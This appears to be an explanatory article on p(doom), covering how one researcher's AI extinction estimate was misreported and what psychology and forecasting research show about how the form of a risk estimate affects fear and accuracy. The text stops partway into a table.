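# Catastrophe risk stated as a number, a range or words: effects on emotion and accuracy

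## What p(doom) is, and four ways of stating a risk

p(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) stands for the probability of X, and AI researchers used it among themselves for years before it reached a wide public in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human goals), replied that Coxon was right, and added a figure. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduced the reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

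The post is short but fairly exact. "It" refers to AI killing all humans, which is narrower than p(doom) because p(doom) also includes permanent losses short of extinction. "Within the next decade" means by about September 2036. The ">" makes 10% a minimum, so Hubinger could have truthfully written the same sentence while believing the risk was 12% or 60%, though a reader may guess that someone who believed 60% would have picked a higher minimum.

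Much of this was lost within days. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept "more than", but Maxwell's headline says just 10%, and Maxwell's opening sentence adds "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not set. Thairath Online's *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026) adds a similar condition, "if development continues without controls". The deadline also changed, probably because Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" appeared side by side. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both and summarized them as a warning about "this decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk, a critic of such numbers, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a "one in ten chance" and later as a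 chance of destruction "by 2030".

A writer who keeps the 10% but moves the deadline from ten years away to the end of 2030 more than doubles the risk, assuming for simplicity that it is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, or roughly 22% over ten years. Hubinger considers the danger from current models low, so he presumably puts most of his 10% late in the ten years, which makes the distortion larger.

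### The reactions

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic. The BBC put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). (The same article wrongly reports that he endorsed a figure of "over" 10%.) But he called an estimate of only 1% silly, according to the account of the interview in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

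Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's usual figure of 10% to 20% is not based on science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, relayed by 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a forecast. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. On this account the number is a warning, and the phrase "a real possibility" would serve much the same purpose.

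The psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague pundits accountable by having them define the event, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) remarked that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everybody dies. He also doubted that trading p(doom) estimates is a good way to open a serious conversation about AI. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has measured or calculated anything, and wrote that it rests on the speaker's reputation. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that when an "alignment science lead" says 10%, most people assume they are hearing an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction.

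The critics are right that the number isn't based on any record of past extinctions, but that doesn't make it meaningless. "I personally think" introduces a report of belief, which can be sincere and informative without being a measurement. The problem is that a percentage looks the same whether it reports a belief or a measurement.

### What counts as doom

People who exchange p(doom) figures often have different events in mind. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The mathematician Tim Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, discusses only extinction by AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity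 can eventually recover. They call it existential if humanity never regains its potential, either because it goes extinct or because, for example, it is ruled by a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

One person's estimate can differ several-fold depending on the event it refers to. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of language model alignment at OpenAI, gave a chance of "doom" approaching 50-50 shortly after AI reaches human level, but a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die (Fortune, 2023). News outlets have also attached the same number, Hinton's 10% to 20%, to different events. 凤凰网 reported it as the chance of extinction in the coming decades, TechSpot as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, and Fortune as the chance of AI wiping out humans after the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).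 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which Windows Central reported as a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all".

Deadlines vary just as much. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people debate how to do the most good, suggested that the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* had encouraged estimates for the whole century, whereas many people now mean ten years or less (*There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*). The commenter pointed out that someone who expects today's methods to stall, but thinks truly general AI will be hard to align, could have a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030. According to the post they were responding to, some people report their "inside view", the probability that their own reasoning yields, while others report the probability they reach after giving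 weight to everyone who disagrees with them. Surveys also get different figures depending on how they ask the question.

### Credence, chance and uncertainty

A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a probability. A person with a 10% credence in a claim thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Every p(doom) is someone's credence, so two people can have different ones without either making an arithmetic mistake.

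Chance, by contrast, is a feature of the world. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even after ten heads in a row. Suppose another coin is bent and could be biased in either direction and to any degree. Before the first toss, 50% is again the sensible credence in heads, since nothing favors either side. If every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start, that credence should rise to 11/12, or about 92%, after ten heads in a row. Both coins started at 50%, but the tosses changed only the figure for the bent coin, because that figure reflected ignorance of the coin's bias rather than a well-understood chance.

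p(doom) is much closer to the bent coin. Axios observed that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while the public hears it as it would hear a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. For a plane, 10% suggests that one flight in ten crashes. For AI there is no such series of cases to count.

A 10% probability that comes from uncertainty is still 10%. If a mechanic has no idea whether a plane is sound and, on reflection, puts the probability of a crash at one in ten, the passengers have as much reason to stay on the ground as they would for any other one-in-ten risk of a crash. The source of the number does affect how far it could move as evidence comes in. Whether it also affects how people feel about the number is a separate question.

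### One belief in four forms

Consider a software engineer who worries about AI. She thinks there is an 80% probability that advanced AI will turn out to be fairly easy to control, in which case she puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. She gives the remaining 20% to the view that control will be hard, in which case she puts the risk at 30%. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she finds each case:

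0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 4% + 6% = 10%

She could state this belief in any of four forms.

| Form | Her statement |
|---|---|
| Point probability (a single number) | "10%", or "1 in 10" |
| Range (a lower and an upper probability) | "Between 5% and 30%" |
| Verbal probability (a word or phrase) | "Unlikely, but a real possibility" |
| Conditional credences (probabilities that assume something else) | "5% if AI is fairly easy to control, 30% if it is hard" |

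The single number is the form she can calculate with. Gowers, for example, estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves over eight million lives in expectation. Nobody could do that calculation with "a real possibility". But "10%" leaves out how she reached her estimate. Someone who thought the risk was 10% however hard AI is to control would give the same number, but if they both learned that control is hard, her estimate would triple and the other person's would not change.

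A range shows some of that spread but omits her best estimate. The midpoint of 5% and 30% is 17.5%, so a listener who takes the midpoint will think she is much more pessimistic than she is. Ranges are also ambiguous. The ends might be her estimates for two scenarios, as here, or the views of two experts, or limits she would be surprised to see new evidence push her past. A range can also be so wide that it excludes very little. Hubinger's ">10%", read literally, is a range from 10% to 100%. When an interviewer asked Hinton in 2023 for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and placed them between "naught percent and 100 percent" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*).

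He then switched to words, saying "it's not inconceivable." Most people talk about likelihood in phrases like this, which don't suggest more precision than the speaker has. The forum post recommends them for a general audience ("It's risky"), on the grounds that most people find explicit probabilities weird. But listeners who want a number have to supply their own. The choice of phrase also affects emphasis. "Unlikely" and "a real possibility" can both describe 10%, but the first draws attention to the catastrophe not happening and the second to its happening.

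Conditional credences show what the risk depends on, but not how likely the conditions are. Without the 80% and the 20%, readers couldn't calculate the engineer's 10% from her 5% and 30%. Her condition is a fact about the technology, which she can only wait to discover, but conditions can also be things people do. One commenter on the forum wanted p(doom) to depend on actions such as adopting effective global regulation, and complained that the bare number makes doom look like a constant of nature. Conditionals can also be chained together and stated in words instead of numbers. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, and that "most people could die" if that happens.

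### Hearing a risk and stating one

The question of whether one form is "better" for the engineer combines at least three things that researchers can measure. The first is the number given, which is whatever she reads or writes down. The second is perceived likelihood, meaning how likely the event feels or how likely she judges it to be, which a researcher might record on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The third is worry, which is repeated thought about a future threat. Worry can become rumination, which here means repetitive negative thinking that is hard to stop, including persistent worry. She could write 10% on two occasions, feel on the second that catastrophe is nearly certain, and sleep badly after both.

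The three need separate measurements because a way of stating a risk can calm someone for a bad reason. If "unlikely" calms the engineer by leading her to believe that the risk is 2%, it has made her belief worse by her own standards. If it calms her but she would still bet at 10%, it has done what a worried person might want from it. A researcher who measured only worry could not tell which of the two had happened.

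Estimates also differ in who makes them. Presentation is the form in which someone shows a person a risk, as when a doctor tells a patient that an operation carries a 10% risk of complications, or when millions of people read Hubinger's post. Elicitation is the form in which someone asks a person to state a risk, as when the interviewer asked Hinton, "Can we put a number on that?" A patient who hears a range from a doctor may learn something about the state of medical knowledge, or may wonder whether the doctor is competent. The engineer who gives herself a range learns nothing new about AI, has no outside authority to trust or blame, and can reconsider the estimate at any hour.

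An experiment can isolate the effect of form more easily when it presents a risk to people than when it asks them to estimate one. A researcher presenting a risk can hold it fixed, show one group "10%" and another "5% to 30%", and attribute any difference in worry to the form. Asking people for an estimate in another form may change the belief itself. Most of the relevant experiments, which come from medicine, environmental risk and forecasting, present risks to participants, and mainly ones that other people had estimated. A p(doom) is usually a person's own estimate, held for years, of an event that has never happened. It remains open whether such a belief feels different as one number, a range, a word or a set of conditional estimates, and whether changing the form can reduce rumination without making the belief less accurate.

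## Why fear does not rise in step with probability

Fear is not proportional to probability. The engineer would not necessarily feel half as afraid at 5% as at 10%, and the form of her estimate can affect her fear even when the number stays the same. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) drew on clinical psychology, neuroscience and decision research to argue that people both judge a risk and have feelings about it. The judgment depends mostly on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. The feelings depend partly on that judgment, but also on things a careful estimate would leave out, such as how easily the person can picture the outcome. The two can conflict, as they do in the many people who are terrified of flying but know that a crash is very unlikely. When that happens, the feelings often decide what the person does.

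Anticipatory emotions, such as fear, are feelings a person has now when thinking about a future event. Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish them from feelings the person expects to have later, such as regret. Extinction would leave nobody to feel regret, so any distress it causes must come beforehand.

### What fear responds to

Fear depends partly on how vividly people picture an outcome. People react more strongly on reading that a truck rolled onto Jack's car and crushed his skull than on reading that Jack died in a car accident, though he dies in both versions. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes". The second policy is worth more because it covers terrorist acts as well as other causes, but its description doesn't bring anything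 to mind.

Fear also grows as an event gets closer. When a researcher told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock in 1, 3 or 12 minutes, those with the shortest wait had the fastest heart rates and reported the most anxiety. In another study, students could earn $1 by telling a joke in front of their class the following week. Six of the nine who agreed backed out when the day came, while none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. Loewenstein and colleagues note, however, that people with certain stress disorders tend to ruminate over remote risks.

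A third influence is dread, psychologists' term for a cluster of features that make a hazard frightening, including a perceived lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. An AI catastrophe has both of these features. It is also new and hard to observe, and these belong to a second cluster of features that raises people's perception of risk.

Probability has a weaker effect on fear. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest this is because fear is largely a reaction to a mental image, and the image is the same whatever the odds. Someone who imagines winning the lottery pictures the same house whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Likewise, someone who imagines AI killing everyone pictures the same scene whether the probability is high or low.

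The most direct evidence comes from experiments in the 1970s in which volunteers waited through a countdown for a possible shock, knowing its strength and probability. Their arousal, measured by heart rate and sweating, rose with the strength of the shock but not with its probability, except that they relaxed when the probability was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that fear may depend on whether harm is possible rather than on how probable it is.

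They also reported unpublished results from a study in which people priced risky investments and rated how worried they would be while waiting for the outcome. The probabilities of gain and loss affected the prices much more than the worry ratings. Their effect on worry wasn't statistically significant, even with thousands of ratings. A strong effect would have been hard to miss, though there may still be a weak one. In all of these studies the researchers supplied the odds, and the worst outcome was a painful shock or a financial loss.

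### Seven dollars and ten dollars

The best-known demonstration uses prices. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others a short, painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median prices:

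| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. Even the amounts for the penalty were not proportional to the odds, since a 1% chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of only 20 cents. But people clearly took the probability of losing money into account, whereas they almost ignored the probability of pain.

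The shock prices are limited evidence. Different people saw the 1% and the 99%, so nobody who offered $7 could compare the lower chance with the higher one. Everyone knows what $20 is worth, but few people have ever had to price avoiding a shock, and someone with no idea of the right price may give a middling answer at any probability.

People take the odds into account when they choose between real shocks. *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007) had 37 volunteers choose 60 times between a stronger, less likely shock to the foot and a weaker, more likely one, and used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to probabilities. As in many experiments with money, people gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. On a measure where 1 means no distortion, the median was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 and 0.70 that others had found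 for imaginary money losses. At 0.685, a 99% chance of a shock counts about 23 times as much as a 1% chance, although the lowest probability in the experiment was one in six, so the weight for 1% is an extrapolation. The 23-fold difference is close to the 18-fold rise in the price of avoiding the $20 penalty, and far larger than the rise from $7 to $10.

A companion experiment on attractive prizes failed to replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee had predicted that people would prefer an emotionally appealing prize over cash more often when both were unlikely than when both were certain. Klein and colleagues (2018) retested this in *Many Labs 2*, a replication project with around 7,000 participants in a typical study. The difference was very small and in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The retest didn't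 cover the shock prices, but it weakens the general theory used to explain them.

A more moderate version of the effect looks sounder. Makani et al. (2024) describe an experiment in which Swiss students said what they would pay to avoid drug side effects such as memory loss, and the researchers used each student's prices to construct matching decisions about money. The matching addresses the objection that one outcome is simply worse than the other. Heard and Rakow (2022) write in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* that students in that experiment looked up outcomes and probabilities equally often when money was at stake, but outcomes more often when the decision concerned side effects.

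In their first study, Heard and Rakow showed 85 psychology students graphs of relative risk (how many times more likely something becomes with exposure). The graphs were identical except for their labels, which were about either smoking and lung cancer or speeding and car crashes. The students rated the higher risk as worse under both labels, but the gap between low and high was smaller for cancer. A second study with 100 people found the same pattern, mostly because people already rated the lower cancer risk as fairly serious. The pattern was clearest when people read a single sentence with one number and least clear when they saw a graph, but the study was too small to establish that the formats differ.

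The participants rated risk, importance and safety, not fear. The dangers were familiar, and the researchers supplied the figures. Still, the ratings suggest that emotion reduces people's sensitivity to probability without eliminating it. Like the participants, most people encounter a p(doom) as one figure in a single sentence.

### Probability neglect

Drawing on findings like these, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. They then worry more than they should and demand costly protection against remote dangers, which officials provide. He says it isn't fully rational to treat a 1% chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance. In his view, when the public fears something that experts consider trivial, it is often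 making a mistake rather than expressing different values.

He cites experiments comparing nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radon, a natural radioactive gas, which mostly doesn't. People responded the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in a million. The difference in outrage between the two hazards affected perceived threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

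Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and ate away at the internal organs. When the risk rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the average price rose from about $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. In dollars the two increases are nearly the same, $123 and $108. Sunstein stresses the percentage increases, 173% and 81%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the percentages differ mainly because the gruesome description started from a higher price. So the experiment does little to show that emotion makes people ignore probability. Even with the plain description, the students would pay on average less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk.

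Critics of the expert view, including the psychologist Paul Slovic, hold that ordinary people have a "rival rationality". They care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly distributed, which a count of expected deaths doesn't measure. Sunstein accepts that people have these concerns and that some are legitimate, but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement. This is hard to settle only by looking at how much people would pay to avoid a risk, because someone who would pay nearly as much to avoid a small risk as a large one may be neglecting the odds, or may object to bearing the risk at all.

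Sunstein allows that when people cannot assign probabilities, they might do well to focus on the worst case. Many people, including some critics of p(doom), would say that an AI catastrophe is such a case. His main examples are also risks that experts consider tiny, such as 1 in a million. Someone who believes the risk of human extinction is 5% and is badly frightened by it isn't overreacting to a remote danger.

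### Does 50% hurt more than 90%?

One experiment seems to imply that fear should peak in the middle of the probability scale. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 people play a guessing game with 320 rounds. In each round the player saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. If there was, the player got a painful shock to the hand. A correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock. The chance of a snake under each rock changed without warning about every 30 rounds, and players had to learn it from experience.

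The researchers inferred from each player's guesses how likely that player thought a snake was, so this experiment, unlike most of those above, tested people's own estimates. They also asked players to rate their stress every few rounds. Stress was highest when a player's estimate was near 50%. It followed p × (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability, which gives 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Pupil size and sweating followed the same curve. *Dread of uncertain pain* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2017) also reported high anxiety when a signal meant a 50/50 chance of a shock.

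The older countdown experiments found that probability made no difference to arousal, but a peak at intermediate probabilities is easy to miss if a researcher looks only for a steady rise. Neither these experiments nor the ones that found a peak show stress rising steadily with probability.

The experiment compared predictable stretches of a game with unpredictable ones, not people who expected the worst with people who were unsure, so it does not show that a p(doom) of 50% should hurt more than one of 90%. Whenever one rock had a 90% chance of hiding a snake, the other had a 10% chance. A player in a "90%" stretch therefore moved back and forth between a probable shock and an improbable one, and could tell which was which. A player in a "50%" stretch could not tell whether a shock was likely. This design explains much of why the formula, taken literally, has the implausible implication that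 a p(doom) of 90% is no more stressful than one of 10%.

The shock is a poor stand-in for a catastrophe. The researchers set it close to "very painful" on each person's own scale, but it was over in an instant and did no harm. Players who were sure a shock was coming could brace for it and use what they had learned in the next round, neither of which is possible with extinction. The wait for a catastrophe also lasts decades instead of seconds, and de Berker and colleagues caution that long-term stress may not behave like short-term stress.

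A toy model makes the difference clearer. Suppose distress has two parts, one from expecting the event and one from not knowing:

distress = a × p + b × p × (1 − p)

Here a is the distress of being certain that the event will happen, and b is how much the person minds uncertainty. Total distress is 0.5a + 0.25b at 50% and 0.9a + 0.09b at 90%, so it is higher at 50% only if b is more than 2.5 times a. That is plausible for a brief shock, because being certain of one causes little distress. For the death of everyone one knows, a is presumably enormous, and 90% should be more distressing. Nobody has measured a or b for an AI catastrophe, and a person who had accepted a 90% chance would have a smaller a than most.

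Another mismatch is that a p(doom) of 50% is mostly uncertainty about what the odds are, like the credence in heads before anyone has tossed the bent coin. De Berker and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty predicted stress less well than the randomness that remains when a player knows the odds.

### People who are good with numbers

Numeracy is skill at understanding and using numbers, including probabilities. In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues found that more numerate people responded emotionally to the odds, rather than simply being less emotional about risk. In one experiment, people could win money by drawing a colored jellybean from one of two bowls. The large bowl held 100 beans, 9 of them colored, and the small one held 10 beans, 1 of them colored. The small bowl gave the better chance, 10% against 9%, but about a third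 of the less numerate people chose the large one, compared with 5% of the more numerate. The less numerate were more swayed by the sight of nine winning beans, while the more numerate reported clearer feelings about the 9% chance.

Such feelings can also mislead. In another experiment, some people rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. Others rated a worse version, with a loss of 5 cents instead of nothing. Among the more numerate people, those who saw the worse bet rated it as more attractive than those who saw the better one did, apparently because $9 looks better next to a 5-cent loss.

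These were small gambles with stated odds, and they involved no fear, so they are only weak evidence about p(doom). They suggest that a numerate person may get more relief than others when her estimate falls, because she can feel the difference between the two figures. For the same reason, a high estimate may upset her more to begin with. Less numerate people may respond more to the words or images used to present the risk, and to whether it appears as a percentage or as "1 in X".

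### From 20% to 5%

Someone might read new research on controlling AI, lower her p(doom) from 20% to 5%, and feel no better. How much better she should have expected to feel depends on what determines fear.

| What fear follows | At 20% | At 5% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 0.20 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Uncertainty, p × (1 − p) | 0.16 | 0.048 | 70% |
| The weight people gave probabilities when choosing between shocks | 0.26 | 0.11 | 56% |
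| Whether the event is possible at all | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Her experience and the countdown experiments both fit the last row best. But no experiment has followed people who lowered their own estimate of a catastrophe's probability, and unlike the people in most of these studies, she can see both figures. Some relief would be unsurprising, especially if she is numerate.

A lack of relief is not a sign that 5% is wrong, or that she doesn't really believe it. If she treats her fear as evidence, she may decide that anything this frightening must be more likely than 5% and raise her estimate again. Or she may keep lowering it in search of relief, but in the countdown experiments relief came only at zero, and she has no grounds for an estimate of zero.

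The same reading may also have convinced her that the dangerous period is the next ten years, not the whole century. The threat would then seem less likely but closer, and she could easily feel worse. Each time she recalculates, she also has to think about the catastrophe again. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a very small risk made people more concerned about it, even when most of the discussion was reassuring.

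A mental image may be easier to change than the feeling it produces. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between products, one of which had a frightening drawback, such as a computer with no protection against power surges. People gave the drawback more weight when asked to think about their feelings, but not if the researchers had also told them not to picture using the product. A power surge is far less serious than the end of the world, and someone who has pictured the end of the world for years may not be able to stop when asked.

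## Single numbers and how the question changes them

In most of the studies of fear, researchers gave people a probability and looked at how they reacted. But someone has to estimate a p(doom) first, often because they were asked for one, and the wording of the question can change their answer more than months of argument do.

The best evidence of this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. The 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They first estimated a long list of risks in private and then debated them online, with cash prizes for the most useful explanations. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in an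 interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

It then went back to the same people with ten examples of events and their probabilities. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". These were the median estimates for 2100:

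| Who answered, and how | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" after seeing the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's second estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction was 600,000 times smaller than its first, although respondents had received no new information about AI. Taken at face value, the typical respondent first thought extinction about as likely as drawing the ace of spades from a deck of cards, then a third as likely as a newborn becoming president.

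The debates in the tournament had much less effect. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger isn't sure that the arguments caused even these changes, because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts.

The experts' answers might also have shifted less than the public's when the question changed, since many of them had thought about these risks for years. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tested this on the experts or the superforecasters. People with a long-held p(doom) are probably more like the experts in this respect.

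### Anchoring or better understanding

One explanation for the drop is anchoring, in which people's answers move towards numbers they have just seen, in this case some very small probabilities. Another is that the examples gave respondents a scale for expressing what they already believed, that extinction was extremely unlikely. Karger thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few things in daily life are that rare.

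The survey can't separate these explanations, because both predict lower answers. It also switched from percentages to "1 in X", added a list of examples and repeated an earlier question, all at once, and the repetition may have suggested to respondents that their first answer was too high. A better experiment would randomly assign people to each combination of format and list, and give some of them a list of fairly common events, such as rolling a six. If people who saw the more common events gave higher answers, that would point to anchoring.

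In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and Karger reports that several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. He doesn't say what share did so. This looks more like anchoring than understanding, since someone who had learned to think about rare events and believed the risk was 1 in 30 million could presumably still have written that. Karger says these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their "1 in X" means something like "extremely unlikely" rather than a specific probability.

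The same could be true of the 2%. Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" as a percentage will probably pick a small whole number, and the only ones below 2 are 1 and 0. So 2% isn't a neutral starting point that the examples then distorted. The survey gives us reason to distrust both figures, and it doesn't show which is closer to what people believe, let alone to the truth.

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether examples make estimates more accurate. Karger tried one on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She guessed the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate more accurate, but this was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't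 know whether examples help on average.

His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on this. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about unlikely events produce more accurate forecasts than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as coming soon. Even a clear result would leave a large gap between lightning deaths, which have a known rate, and AI catastrophes, which don't. Karger hopes to narrow it with questions of intermediate difficulty, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time.

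### Boxes, sliders and buttons

The way people enter their answer also matters. The research group AI Impacts describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one, in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It asked how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button showing a range. They then read an argument about AI risk and answered again.

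Before reading anything, people who answered using buttons gave substantially lower estimates than the others. Nathan Young, who ran the poll with a colleague, suggests that the buttons for "<1%" and "1-5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The institute's survey had a similar result, but its small numbers appeared in a list of examples rather than in the answer scale.

With the slider, people's answers moved more often in both directions after they read an argument, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Across all three input types in the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same one. Some of these changes had little to do with the arguments. As a control, AI Impacts included an "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant in the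 polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and its overall median of 11% may partly reflect how the pollsters coded the popular 5-25% button. They converted each button to a number using roughly the geometric mean of its range, which for that button is about 11%.

If the engineer with a 10% p(doom) sets a slider to 12% one evening and 9% the next, she has probably not changed her mind, but she may still take the rise to 12% as bad news.

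The surveys differed in more than the choice of input, so that choice can't be assumed to explain the gap between 2% in one and 11% in the other. AI Impacts assumed that very advanced AI gets built, set no deadline, and counted disempowerment as well as extinction. Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 70% among 89 people who had just attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey asked them about extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI development, and people who attend such an event are not a random sample.

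An older set of experiments shows a smaller effect of wording on people's judgments about themselves. In *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, college students answered 40 two-option general-knowledge questions and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Some gave a probability, while others estimated how many they would get right out of 100 questions about which they felt equally certain. The second group tended to give lower figures and claimed complete certainty less often. Thinking about 100 similar questions may have reminded them of times when they had felt sure and been wrong, but nobody has memories like that to draw on when judging the risk of human extinction.

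### When 50% means "I don't know"

People say "fifty-fifty" when two outcomes are equally likely, but also when they have no idea. A questionnaire records both as 50%. Karger assumed the second use when he explained why the institute would not reward forecasters for predicting strangers' answers. He said a random person in New York, asked about a complex topic, would probably say 50%. Some researchers tell respondents what 50% means. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI systems could have experiences, defined it as "equally likely as unlikely". That may stop some people from answering 50% when they have no idea, but it doesn't help them estimate the probability.

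A few people who answer 50% because they don't know can distort an average. If 90 people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 10 people write 50% because they don't know, the mean is 6.8%, more than three times the estimate given by everyone with an opinion. The median stays at 2%. AI Impacts' mean of 24% was more than twice its median. "Don't know" answers may account for part of that difference, though some people do believe that the risk is 50% or more.

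In any case, ignorance doesn't justify 50%. That was a sensible credence for the bent coin because nothing favored heads over tails. The two possibilities for AI aren't alike in that way, because "AI doesn't cause human extinction" covers every future except those in which it does. Someone who knew nothing about AI, pandemics or asteroids, and gave each a 50% chance of being what ends humanity, would have probabilities that add up to 150%.

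The ambiguity can be unpleasant for an anxious person. She might say 50% because she has no idea how likely the catastrophe is, then later remember the figure as an even chance that everyone she knows will die.

### How a given number feels

Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 466 findings from 161 articles on how the form of a probability affects people's reactions to it. Their review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, is part of a larger project called Making Numbers Meaningful. In the studies, patients or other members of the public saw a health risk estimated by someone else. The review is especially useful here because it separates perceived likelihood from feelings such as worry, though researchers often call both "risk perception".

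| Change in presentation | Perceived likelihood | Worry or concern |
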